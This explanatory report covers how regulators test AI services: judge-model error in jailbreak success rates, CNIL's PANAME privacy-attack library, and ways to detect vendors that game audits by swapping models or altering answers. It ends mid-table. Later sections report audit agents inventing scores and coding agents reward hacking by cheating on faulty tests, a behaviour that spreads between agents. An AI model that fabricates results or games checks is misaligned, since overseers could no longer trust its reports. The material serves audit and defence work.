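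The estimated true rate depends heavily on the judge model's specificity. It would be 8% if the specificity were 97%, and zero if it were 90%. The official can only estimate the specificity, by having people label a sample of the responses. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in this estimate. If the official ran 1,000 attacks and estimated the judge model's reliability from 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the interval would run from zero to about 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 100 failures, so labelling more failures would narrow the interval much more than running more attacks.

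Judge models can be far less reliable than in this example. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judge models with human labels on 6,642 responses to red-teaming attacks. On a selection split equally between harmful and harmless responses, the models' accuracy was close to 50%. These cases were unusually hard because people labelled only responses that another judge model had already marked as harmful. The paper's counts of harmful and harmless labels contradict its percentages, so it's unclear how often that first judge model was wrong. The result shows that judge models struggle to confirm a suspected success, but it doesn't show that they are useless on ordinary responses.

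False positives accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a chatbot never misbehaves, the judge model wrongly flags 5% of its replies, and its errors are independent. If the attacker gets 50 attempts at each goal and one flagged reply counts as success, the reported success rate will be 92%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this pattern in an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest reported success rate of those tested and the lowest after correction.

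Adding more judge models may not solve the problem, because in the same experiments the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict. A person reading the flagged replies would do better, and would need to confirm only one to prove that an attack can succeed.

A judge model's failure to flag a successful attack is harder to notice than a false alarm, because nobody reads the transcripts it has passed. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judge models the same instructions for labelling the same 900 responses as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The smaller models tended to label harmful instructions as evasion when they appeared in a story or historical account.

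On a second set of 900 responses, one small judge model found no compliance, while Bin Safi's reference judge found 128 cases, or 14.2%, and human labels suggested that even this was too low. An official who relied on the small judge and divided 3 by 900 would wrongly conclude that the true rate was below 0.33%. The two judge models still agreed on 78% of the responses, since most were plain refusals. Bin Safi recommends printing how often each judge model used each label. This is free and a non-specialist could do it, and a zero beside "compliance" would at least prompt someone to read some of the evasions.

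### Comparing success rates

A regulator often wants to know which of two services is worse, or whether a service has improved. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates often can't show this, because the same name covers different measurements.

Attack success rates can differ because the attacks were given different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two ways to make a model comply with harmful requests, which had success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request and having a model choose the most promising, while the 31% came from a single response to each request. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%.

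Repeating a plain harmful request can work about as well as a specialised attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent such requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one of the 50 attempts succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another evaluation, which used a different judge, the best of 17 specialised methods scored 88% on the same model.

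The number of attempts an audit should make depends on the risk. A customer in crisis will probably ask a bank's chatbot for help only once or twice, so the failure rate for a single attempt matters most. A criminal trying to make the chatbot transfer money can keep trying for hours, so the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds matters more.

An attack's goals also have to match the rules being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one collection of supposedly harmful requests that includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of its ten requests about political activities, they found only one that clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Attacks on a chatbot that answers such questions will have a high success rate even though the chatbot has done nothing wrong.

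Using the same judge model for two services doesn't make their reported attack success rates comparable, because the judge's errors may differ between them. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues constructed, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge model is 80% accurate on each. The reported rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first system and misses more successes on the second. They also cite a case in which judge models often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

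Correcting the rates can make the comparison worse if the official measures the judge model's errors on one chatbot and applies them to the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with judge models that marked answers to exam questions. In one subject, the corrected rates ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 in the official's example but was as low as 0.09 in Fiedler's. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. An official comparing two banks' chatbots therefore needs human labels for both.

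In their account of Tencent's tool, Yang and colleagues describe success rates as comparable across models. This can be true if the tool runs the same attacks against each model, with the same goals and limits, but they would still have to check the judge model's errors for each model tested. A success rate from Tencent's tool can't be compared with one from Dreadnode's agent without repeating one of the tests.

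### From a measurement to a finding

Suppose the official has done all this properly and has a lower bound of 0.9 for the age service and a corrected success rate of 5.9% for the chatbot. Neither figure establishes a breach until someone sets an acceptable limit, which an attack cannot determine.

Sometimes a regulator or a data protection agreement has already set a required privacy level, and Dorseuil and colleagues discuss audits against such a threshold. If the limit is an ε of 0.5, a valid bound of 0.9 shows a violation. But legal duties rarely include a number. The French test of whether a model counts as anonymous, for instance, is a legal standard, and someone has to decide what attack score would fail it.

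Chouldechova and colleagues note that when a regulation defines the bad behaviour, the standard for judging a response is an expert's ruling on whether it broke the regulation. A judge model only approximates that ruling. Rating a conversation about debt as "concerning", for example, is not the same as applying consumer credit law.

Whoever sets a threshold must also decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under one possible rule, a service fails if the lower bound on its leakage exceeds the limit. This protects honest vendors from false alarms, but any service can pass if the assessor's attack is weak enough. The opposite rule would require the vendor to show that leakage is below the limit. No attack can show that, so the vendor would need a mathematical proof and evidence that its software follows the proof. For the chatbot, a large random sample of conversations could meet such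 a rule if people or a well-tested judge model had checked the replies.

The acceptable rate also depends on the harm. A bank might reasonably tolerate clumsy wording in 1% of its chatbot's conversations, but not the same rate of helping customers empty their savings accounts during manic episodes. If the law forbids something outright, one confirmed transcript is enough to prove a violation, and the rate affects only the size of the penalty. In every other case, the regulator should publish the threshold, the measure and the permitted number of attempts before the test, because an official who chooses them after seeing the scores can make almost any service pass or fail.

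## The French data protection authority's attack toolkit

In the EU, an attack test can help decide whether data protection law applies to a model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. A photograph of someone's face is personal data, but the weights of a model trained on such photographs are numbers, and a vendor may argue that they identify nobody.

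In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national authorities consistent, when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The board answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Such a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about the people in its training set is "insignificant". This covers data extracted from the model itself and data obtained from its answers, even by accident. The standard applies to each person, so a model can fail it even if the risk is insignificant for nearly everyone.

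The opinion doesn't bind the British ICO, so suppose that the official works for CNIL and the age service's vendor also supplies French websites. If the vendor broke the law by training on mugshots but the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model, and the breach shouldn't make it unlawful to run the service. If the model still holds personal data, running it may be unlawful too, and the authority has to decide that case by case. The vendor therefore has a strong reason to claim that the model is anonymous. The photographs that visitors upload remain personal data either way.

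The vendor has to support the claim. The board tells authorities to examine the vendor's documentation, including records of who attacked the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from this that the vendor's measures worked, it can conclude that the vendor has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. An official therefore doesn't have to accept the claim just because their own attack finds nothing.

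Passing attack tests isn't enough for the vendor either, because the board treats good results as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Authorities should also look at how the vendor chose its data sources, whether it removed unnecessary personal data, and whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy.

### Deciding whether a model needs an attack test

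CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) turns the opinion into a procedure for providers. Any provider that trains a model on personal data should carry out and document this analysis, which starts with a list of signs that the model may have memorised some of the data.

Some signs concern the training data, such as identifying details (names, faces or exact dates of birth) and rare or duplicated records, which models tend to memorise first. Others concern the model, such as many parameters relative to the amount of data, overfitting, no formal privacy guarantees, or fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) on personal data. CNIL also asks whether the model is meant to produce data resembling its training data, and whether published attacks have worked on similar models.

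One strong sign can be enough to require an attack test, but a model with none of the signs may still need one. The age service would almost certainly need a test because its model was trained on faces and Wu and colleagues have successfully attacked their own age models.

In one of CNIL's examples, a neural network learns to recognise household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data had a particular appliance, the network may be much more confident about those homes than about other homes with the same appliance. Someone could use the difference to work out which homes supplied the data.

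### The lung-cancer model

Another of CNIL's examples is a model that predicts the risk of lung cancer among people exposed to certain air pollutants. It was trained on patients' locations, medical histories and habits. Some parts of the region had few patients in the database, so their records are rare. CNIL considers this rarity enough to require a test, because an attacker might use the model's risk scores to find out whether those patients have lung cancer.

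The published example stops there. A tester continuing it would have to work out which means an attacker is "reasonably likely" to use. This depends on what else the attacker would need to know, how much time and money finding it out would take, and what techniques exist or are in development. To attack the lung-cancer model, someone would probably need a patient's address, medical history and habits. A stranger would struggle to get all three, but a relative or an insurer might already have them.

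The tester must also consider people without authorized access, and the possibility that someone gets hold of the model itself. Keeping the model on a hospital's internal network reduces the risk but doesn't automatically make it anonymous.

Because the standard depends on available technology, attack agents could affect whether a model legally counts as anonymous, as well as help to test it. An attack that only a specialist could run may once have been considered unlikely to be used. InferPilot ran several attacks for 63 cents plus computing time, and if such agents become easy to get, ordinary attackers could presumably use them too. A model could then stop being anonymous without anyone changing it. CNIL recommends that providers regularly check whether their analysis is still valid as techniques improve.

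CNIL also recommends starting with the easiest attacks. For the lung-cancer model, the tester might enter a real patient's details and see whether the risk score is unusually extreme. A heavy smoker may get a high score anyway, so the tester needs to compare the patient with similar people who weren't in the training data. There may not be many such people in an area with few patients.

An average score could also hide the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tester tries a membership attack on 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, including 12 of each from one remote valley. The attack flags 10 of the valley's 12 members and none of its 12 non-members, but does no better than guessing on everyone else, so its overall accuracy is 50.1%. A report giving only this figure would make the model look anonymous, although the attack exposes most of the valley's patients.

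If an easy attack works, the provider can stop testing and treat every type of data in the training set as equally easy to extract, or it can try harder attacks to find out which types are really at risk.

CNIL illustrates the choice with a hospital that builds a language model to help write consultation reports. The hospital trains the model on public text, then fine-tunes it on medical reports in which codes or similar stand-ins replace the patients' identities. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text. If the hospital stops testing there, it has to assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract. Further tests may show that they are much harder to extract, and the safeguards the hospital needs depend on the result.

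### The legal consequences of the result

If the likelihood of extraction is insignificant, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model, and the provider keeps the analysis in case CNIL asks for it. Otherwise, the provider needs a legal basis for using the model and must inform the people concerned, let them exercise their rights and keep the model secure. Neither CNIL nor the board defines "insignificant" with a numerical threshold.

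A provider can also build protections around a model that isn't anonymous, such as restricting who can use it, making its answers less precise and monitoring for attacks. If the protections are strong enough, use of the whole system may fall outside the GDPR, but CNIL requires attack tests in every such case. Users must also have no reasonable means of recovering the model. Model stealing may matter because an attacker could study a close copy without the protections.

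If someone extracts personal data from a model that its provider had judged anonymous, the provider has to consider whether this is a data breach. If a breach is likely to put people at risk, the provider must notify CNIL within 72 hours, and it may have to tell those people if the risk is high. The provider isn't necessarily at fault, since it may have done a thorough analysis before an unforeseeable advance in attacks. In serious cases, CNIL may still require it to retrain or delete the model.

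### PANAME

Providers that follow this procedure will usually have to run attacks. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the notice that launched the toolkit project on 26 June 2025, lists three obstacles to doing so. The research literature is large and scattered, and navigating it takes time and expertise that small companies may lack. Researchers mostly write attack code for scientific papers, so it needs a lot of work before a company can use it on a product. There was also no common framework for coding the tests.

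PANAME, short for Privacy Auditing of AI Models, is meant to remove these obstacles with a free software library. PEReN, the French state's digital regulation unit, is mainly responsible for writing the library. ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge of attacks on computer systems. IPoP, a research project led by the computing institute Inria, provides the scientific direction. CNIL manages the project and handles the legal side.

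The partners tested the library with volunteers in 2026. Companies, public bodies and laboratories established in the EU could apply. Participants were not paid, but they could test their own models before the library was released. On the application form, CNIL asked about the model and its training data, the attacks the applicant wanted to try, and the staff and computers available.

About thirty companies took part in the trial of PANAME, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, dates the first version to Monday 7 December 2026, in line with the project's 18-month schedule. A trial of that size should have exposed many practical problems with connecting the library to real products, but the number of participants doesn't indicate how reliably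 the library detects leaks. Measuring that would require tests on models whose leakage the partners already knew.

An audit with PANAME has five steps. If the vendor of the age service used it, they would go roughly as follows:

1. *Model connection.* The library has ready-made connectors for services that accept requests in the style of OpenAI's API, for language models stored in the GGUF file format, and for "TorchClassifier" models. The last are presumably classifiers built with PyTorch, a common programming toolkit, so the vendor might be able to load its age model this way.
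2. *Dataset set-up.* The vendor prepares the photographs for the test, including known members and non-members for membership inference.
3. *Attack execution.* The vendor runs membership inference, attribute inference or data reconstruction, with black-box or white-box access.
4. *Risk metrics.* The library turns the results into measures of risk.
5. *Report generation.* The library produces a report, which the vendor can add to its documentation for CNIL.

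The official would find the library harder to use from outside. The official doesn't have the model's files, and a connector for chatbot-style requests probably wouldn't work because the age service takes images and returns ages. A programmer could write another connector, which the library's modular design should make easier, but the official would still have no list of training photographs for the second step.

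CNIL designed PANAME mainly for organisations that need to assess their own models, and an authority may benefit most from the reports those organisations produce. An official could read fifty reports in a common format more easily than fifty that each used different code and measures. The official could also ask a vendor to repeat a test with different photographs.

Data Governance Signal doesn't list model stealing among the library's attacks. The library's tests measure leaks of personal data, so they can't show whether a bank's chatbot gives harmful advice.

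The partners warn that a negative result can't rule out leakage. Data Governance Signal advises companies to record a result as one input to a risk assessment, not as proof of anonymity. The partners also plan a scientific challenge, which might reveal attacks that the first version misses, and a practical workshop in early 2027.

An OECD catalogue of AI tools describes *Privacy Meter* as open-source software that, like PANAME, runs inference attacks. It also writes extensive reports, and companies can use it for a data protection impact assessment, the analysis that the GDPR requires when a use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. PANAME's main advantage is probably that CNIL helped to build it, so a French company that uses it can at least expect the regulator to understand the test.

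### When the test itself uses personal data

A successful extraction attack produces information about real people. In its call for volunteers, CNIL warned that testing models that may have been trained on personal data can count as processing personal data under the GDPR. A list of known members of the training set is usually personal data too. Inaccurate results can also count, because the EDPB includes statistically inferred personal data even when it is wrong, so a wrong guess at someone's income could fall under the GDPR.

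CNIL considered that the tests in the PANAME trial could count as scientific research, which the GDPR defines broadly enough to include developing and demonstrating technology. CNIL cited the tests' common, reproducible method, the fact that public bodies ran the project, and their plan to share the library and the lessons learned. The research purpose helped the volunteers because the law presumes research to be compatible with a company's original purpose for using the data, in this case training a model.

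Each volunteer remained legally responsible for its own tests. It had to obtain the model and data lawfully and document its legal basis. It also had to limit the tests to research, run them in a secure environment, restrict access to authorised people and keep a record of what they did. No one was allowed to use the results to make decisions about individuals.

The official's investigation wouldn't fit these terms, because the official would be checking whether a particular woman's mugshot was in the training data and then making a decision about her complaint. That would need a legal basis that covers investigations. A commercial assessor might also struggle to present a routine audit as research, particularly if the client keeps the results secret.

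An attack agent sends its observations to a language model, which often runs on another company's servers. This is probably harmless when an observation contains only an accuracy figure, but if it contains a patient's record that the attack has just extracted, the tester has passed medical data to that company. The tester could avoid this by running the language model on its own machines or by giving the agent only scores. Record-keeping should be easier with an agent, since it can save every action automatically.

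### Combining the library with an agent

PANAME gives testers common code for the attacks, but someone still has to connect the model, prepare the data, pick the attacks and choose the settings. If an attack needs shadow models, someone has to supply those as well.

An agent could take over much of this work. For the age service, it might write the missing connector, choose a collection of faces and train the shadow models. It could follow CNIL's advice to start with easy attacks and move on to harder ones. It could also search a vendor's training data for duplicates and unusual records. InferPilot already makes several of these choices, though Wu and colleagues gave it their own attack scripts. No agent could work out for itself which photographs a vendor had used, and deciding what counts as "insignificant" is a legal judgement.

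The agent would make the audit harder to repeat. Two testers who use the same version of PANAME with the same data and settings should get similar scores, apart from chance differences in any models they train. An agent may choose different data or settings each time it runs, and InferPilot's scores against some services varied widely partly for this reason. The provider of the agent's language model may also have withdrawn the model by the time a vendor challenges the result.

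If the official compares ten age services using identical attack settings, the attack may suit some models better than others and miss leaks in the rest. An agent can adapt the attack to each service and will probably find more leaks. But a difference between two scores could then mean either that one service leaks more or that the agent found better settings for it.

The agent could search for a good attack and save its choices as an ordinary PANAME script, which would keep most of both advantages. The official would then run the script on fresh records, and anyone with the same access could repeat that run without the agent. The script would not show whether the agent had missed a better attack, and if the agent had, every repetition would produce the same falsely reassuring result.

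### Attack tests in enforcement

CNIL's guidance and its PANAME documents cover tests that organisations run on their own models. They mention no case in which an authority attacked a model to enforce the law, so they give officials no precedent for doing so.

Under the board's opinion, an authority may be able to act without running an attack. It can ask for the vendor's analysis and find a failure of accountability if the vendor has none, or if the analysis doesn't support the claim of anonymity. This takes less technical skill than an attack and doesn't require access to the model.

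An attack would be more useful against a vendor with a thorough file. If the vendor's tests found no leak but the official's attack recovers recognisable training photographs by reasonable means, the claim of anonymity fails. Membership inference would produce weaker evidence, especially if the vendor supplied no photographs known to be outside the training set for measuring the attack's error rate. The EDPB cites a 2024 paper by Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr titled *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. If the vendor handed over its training records, the official could search them for mugshots and would need the attack only to help decide whether the GDPR applies to the finished model.

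## Checking that the test was real

If an attack test can decide a case, the company under test has a reason to influence it. Internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in December 2025 describe a similar situation. According to Carrier Management (2025), Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching its public Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well it was tackling scam advertisements. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find the scams. They then ran the same searches and deleted what came up, as Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. Japan never imposed the advertiser checks it had been considering, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A Meta spokesperson said the removals were genuine enforcement.

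The official testing the age service could be misled in the same way. If an attack agent runs the test, its report may describe work the agent never did.

### Showing the auditor a different service

The vendor could recognise the official's account from its name or payment details, or from odd queries such as 20 slightly altered copies of one photograph. It could then send those queries to a second model that has memorised less. A bank could put a strict filter on its chatbot's replies until the audit ends. A service may also change during a test without any intent to deceive. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. Language models may also recognise a test and behave better during it, even if the provider does nothing.

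Research on fairness audits shows how few answers a provider may need to change. Suppose the official checks whether the age service accepts men and women as adults at similar rates. The service fails if the gap between the two rates, d, exceeds a limit, ε. Changing one answer moves the gap by at most 1/n, where n is the number of photographs in the smaller group. To pass, the vendor therefore has to change at least this many answers:

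(|d| − ε) × n

If an audit tests 200 men and 200 women and finds a gap one percentage point over the limit, the vendor could bring the gap down to the limit by changing 2 of the 400 answers (0.01 × 200 = 2). A membership score usually depends on more answers, but a vendor with a second model could change them all automatically.

An auditor who can query only an address set up for the audit can't detect when a vendor manipulates its answers to meet the test's threshold, according to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023). The auditor therefore needs a second source, such as an ordinary customer's account. An image model should normally estimate the same age for the same photograph each time, so any difference between the two sources needs an explanation. The auditor should query the ordinary account first, because the vendor could otherwise recognise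 the photographs from the audit and repeat its earlier answers.

Photographs of people whose ages are known provide another check, because answers the vendor has altered to look fair may be suspiciously inaccurate. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that this check fails if the vendor knows the auditor's reference data, since it can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate. If an official uses a well-known public collection of faces, the vendor may already have the correct ages. Sending all the photographs in one batch also helps the vendor, because it can look at the whole test before answering.

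Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the vendor which answers the official will use in the audit. The vendor and the official agree on, say, 2,000 photographs. The vendor records its answer to each and sends the official a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list, so that the vendor can't change the answers later. The official then collects 400 of the answers by private information retrieval, a method of fetching entries from a database without revealing which ones.

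The 400 include a few "canaries", which are photographs for which the official already has the service's real answer, perhaps from an ordinary account. If the vendor changes m of n answers, the official has k canaries, and each has a probability q of going unrecognised, then the chance of catching the vendor is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

In the ordinary audit, with two changed answers out of 400, five canaries and q = 0.8, the chance of catching the vendor is about 2%. When the official's choice is hidden, changing about 220 of the 2,000 answers is enough to give the vendor a 95% chance of passing, according to the formula from Godinot and colleagues. The chance of catching it then rises to about 37%. The formula may overstate the number of changes needed, so a real vendor could probably make fewer and run less risk.

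In calculations for three real datasets, hiding the choice often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The chance stayed very low where the smaller group made up only 8% of the data, even with 50 canaries. The method also can't stop the vendor from answering all 2,000 questions with a better model than the public gets, which only the canaries could reveal.

### Detecting a swapped model

The bank may rent its chatbot's language model from another company, which could save money by secretly supplying a cheaper one. The substitute might be a smaller model, a model from another developer, or a compressed copy that stores the original's weights less precisely. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to detect such substitutions from outside.

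| Check | What it can detect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model what it is | The model's family or developer | A hidden instruction can make it give another name, and it rarely knows its own size |
| Training a classifier on samples of text | A different model, about 98% of the time in earlier research | Guesses at random between a model and its compressed copy |
| Comparing many replies statistically | Some full replacements of large models | Does no better than chance when the substitute writes 20% of replies |
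| Setting standard exam questions | A much weaker model | One compressed model scored 77.8% and its original 78.2%, and providers can recognise the questions |
| Comparing the probabilities of words | Even small changes to a model | Needs a copy of the real model and a provider that returns probabilities |

Even an exact comparison of text can mislead. Cai and colleagues set models to always choose the most probable next word, but the replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies. Differences in hardware and software were probably enough to change the wording.

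Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) allow for such differences in *API-TAIL*, a test that needs only text. The auditor sends about 200 ordinary prompts and runs a copy of the claimed model over each reply. For each token (a word or part of one), the copy gives a surprisal, s = −log(q), where q is the probability it assigned to that token. The reply's score is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where H is the surprisal that the copy expects on average at that point and σ² is its variance. Replies from the real model should score near zero, while those from another model often contain tokens that the copy finds surprising.

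Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the auditor adjusts the copy's temperature (how random its choices are) until the scores centre on zero. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would plausibly produce, another model probably wrote some of them.

The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. An audit cost less than 16 cents in service charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. The test was weakest when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. In one such set-up, it detected the substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the replies.

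The test can't check closed models such as GPT or Claude, because the auditor needs the claimed model's weights. The bank's system prompt would also be a problem. The test flagged one service, which adds its own prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. The official would probably have to get the prompt from the bank to avoid accusing it wrongly.

The age service returns no text, but the official could record its exact probabilities for a few hundred photographs and send the same photographs again each month. A change in the probabilities would show that the vendor had altered something, but not whether the service now leaks more.

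### When the agent's report is wrong

The official could confirm that the service was genuine and still receive a false report. An agent can invent missing scores, as an early test of general agents for InferPilot showed. It can also stop before the work is done, or satisfy a measure of success without doing what the measure is meant to check.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tricks such as recognising the faulty test and returning the answer that would pass it. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed that test, or stop and report the fault.

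Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

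Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating also depended heavily on the model. Most of the agents used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

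All of these agents worked on programming problems, not audits, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The percentages therefore don't predict how often an audit agent would cheat, but some audit agents work under similar conditions. An agent that must produce a score for every attack has a comparable problem when an attack can't run. The agents in Tran and colleagues' AutoMIA learn from a shared database of earlier designs, so a design that exploited a scoring error could spread. InferPilot's attack agents keep separate memories, which should reduce this risk.

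Vaid found that agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% for agents that started with an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. The official should therefore start a new agent for each service. Deleting rejected results from any shared record may also help, though Vaid hasn't tested that.

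### Checking the agent's work

The other checks depend on complete logs. The program that runs the agent should save every query, answer, command and score as it happens, including failed attempts. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a scale of evidence with the agent's own summary at the bottom. Above that are logs that the agent can't alter but the company running the agent can. Next are signed records whose fingerprints an outside witness holds, so that any later change can be detected. Records produced inside secure hardware rank highest.

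An authentic record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that checked 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. Most of the time, it had stopped at its limit of about eight megabytes. A signature on such a record would be valid even though the record covered only part of the page. The official's log should therefore state how many queries the agent planned, how many it completed and what it left out.

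The official also has to use the same versions of the agent, its language model, its prompts and its attack scripts throughout, and record which settings were actually in force. If the provider of the language model updates it halfway through a comparison of ten age services, the results for the later services come from a different tester.

With these records, the official can replay the successful attacks without the agent. For the age service, an ordinary script can recalculate the membership score from the saved answers, which would expose an invented figure. It can then send the same photographs again to check the saved answers. For the bank's chatbot, the script sends the saved messages in several new conversations, because the replies vary. Practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) wanted attacks they could repeat after a fix,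 and they wanted someone to evaluate the audit agents themselves.

Replaying successful attacks can't show what the agent missed. The official can measure that by planting faults that a working audit must find. A specialist could build 20 small age models that have memorised known photographs and mix them with 20 that were not trained on those photographs. An agent that finds all 20 leaks probably detects leaks of this kind at least 86% of the time (the 95% lower confidence limit). The harmless models are just as important, because an agent that calls every model leaky would also find all 20. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend always reporting the rates of missed leaks and false alarms together.

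The official can also plant a task that can't succeed, such as testing a service whose address doesn't work. If the agent reports a score instead of saying that the test couldn't run, it made the score up. An agent's results on planted faults are weak evidence of how well it finds other kinds of fault. It might detect obvious leaks but miss faint ones.

A second agent can repeat the work, but it may make the same mistakes. If each agent misses a fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

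p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Suppose each agent misses a given fault 10% of the time. Two agents would both miss it 1% of the time if their errors were independent, and 10% of the time if they always erred together. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine judge models from seven families that provided only about as much information as two independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which two agents would both miss the fault 5% of the time. Those models were judging text, so the correlation between audit agents could be quite different. Still, the official should choose a second agent built on another company's model and use a fixed script for anything it can check, such as arithmetic.

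### Secure hardware

The official may still have to trust whoever ran the test and kept the log. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, replace some of that trust with an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted and whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. In outline, the procedure works like this:

1. The enclave starts, and its chip signs a fingerprint of the software inside. The provider and the auditor compare this with the published version.
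2. The provider uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted test code and questions. Neither can read the other's files.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. A signed statement, called an attestation, ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, code and questions. It goes into a public log.
4. When a customer later uses the service, an enclave checks that the model has the same fingerprint and signs each reply.

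The last step addresses the problem of swapped models, because a customer can check that the audited model wrote the reply.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their enclaves ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor without an enclave. A three-million-token test of the bank's chatbot would cost $174 instead of $3.60 and take about 19 days instead of four hours. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors instead of a graphics processor, since the enclave itself roughly doubled the price.

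Newer graphics processors can run enclaves themselves. On an Nvidia H100, Cai and colleagues found that enclave protection reduced tokens per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one. The slowdown is therefore no longer a strong objection for a model that fits on one such processor. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports a trial of H100 enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that weren't in public use.

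An attestation proves that certain code ran on a certain model and produced a certain result, but not that the test was any good. If the vendor supplies 500 photographs labelled as training data, the attestation can prove that the attack used them, but not that the label is true. The attestation also can't show what a filter outside the enclave does. If nobody checks the signatures on the replies, the vendor could give the public another model. Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in that hardware.

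Attack agents complicate the procedure because they choose each query after seeing the last answer. The agent and its language model could run inside an enclave too, or the system could sign every query and answer as it occurs. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a design that combines the two, but they analyse it on paper and haven't tested it on a working service.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof provides similar evidence without special hardware. The vendor first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The official sends a photograph, and the vendor returns an age estimate with a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

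Such proofs take a lot of computing. Schnabl and colleagues call one system for machine-learning models "orders of magnitude slower", but they didn't measure the slowdown. The method is probably more practical for a small age model than for a large chatbot.

The vendor could also commit to a well-behaved model for the audit and serve customers a different one, unless customers also receive proofs. Auditors can cheat too. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a provider that works through a dishonest auditor, and points out that a proof of correct calculation doesn't show that the auditor's inputs were the model's real answers. An official who gets a proof from a third-party assessor would still have to check where the assessor's data came from.

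### How much rests on the provider's word

Few audits will use all these checks, so a report should say what its authors had to accept without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels for audits of the leading AI companies. Its cost figures are rough estimates, and its dates are predictions from January 2026.

| Level | What the conclusion rests on | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
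| 1. Limited | A few weeks of tests, with the company's statements taken largely at face value | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Mainly evidence that the auditor gathers over months, assuming that the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
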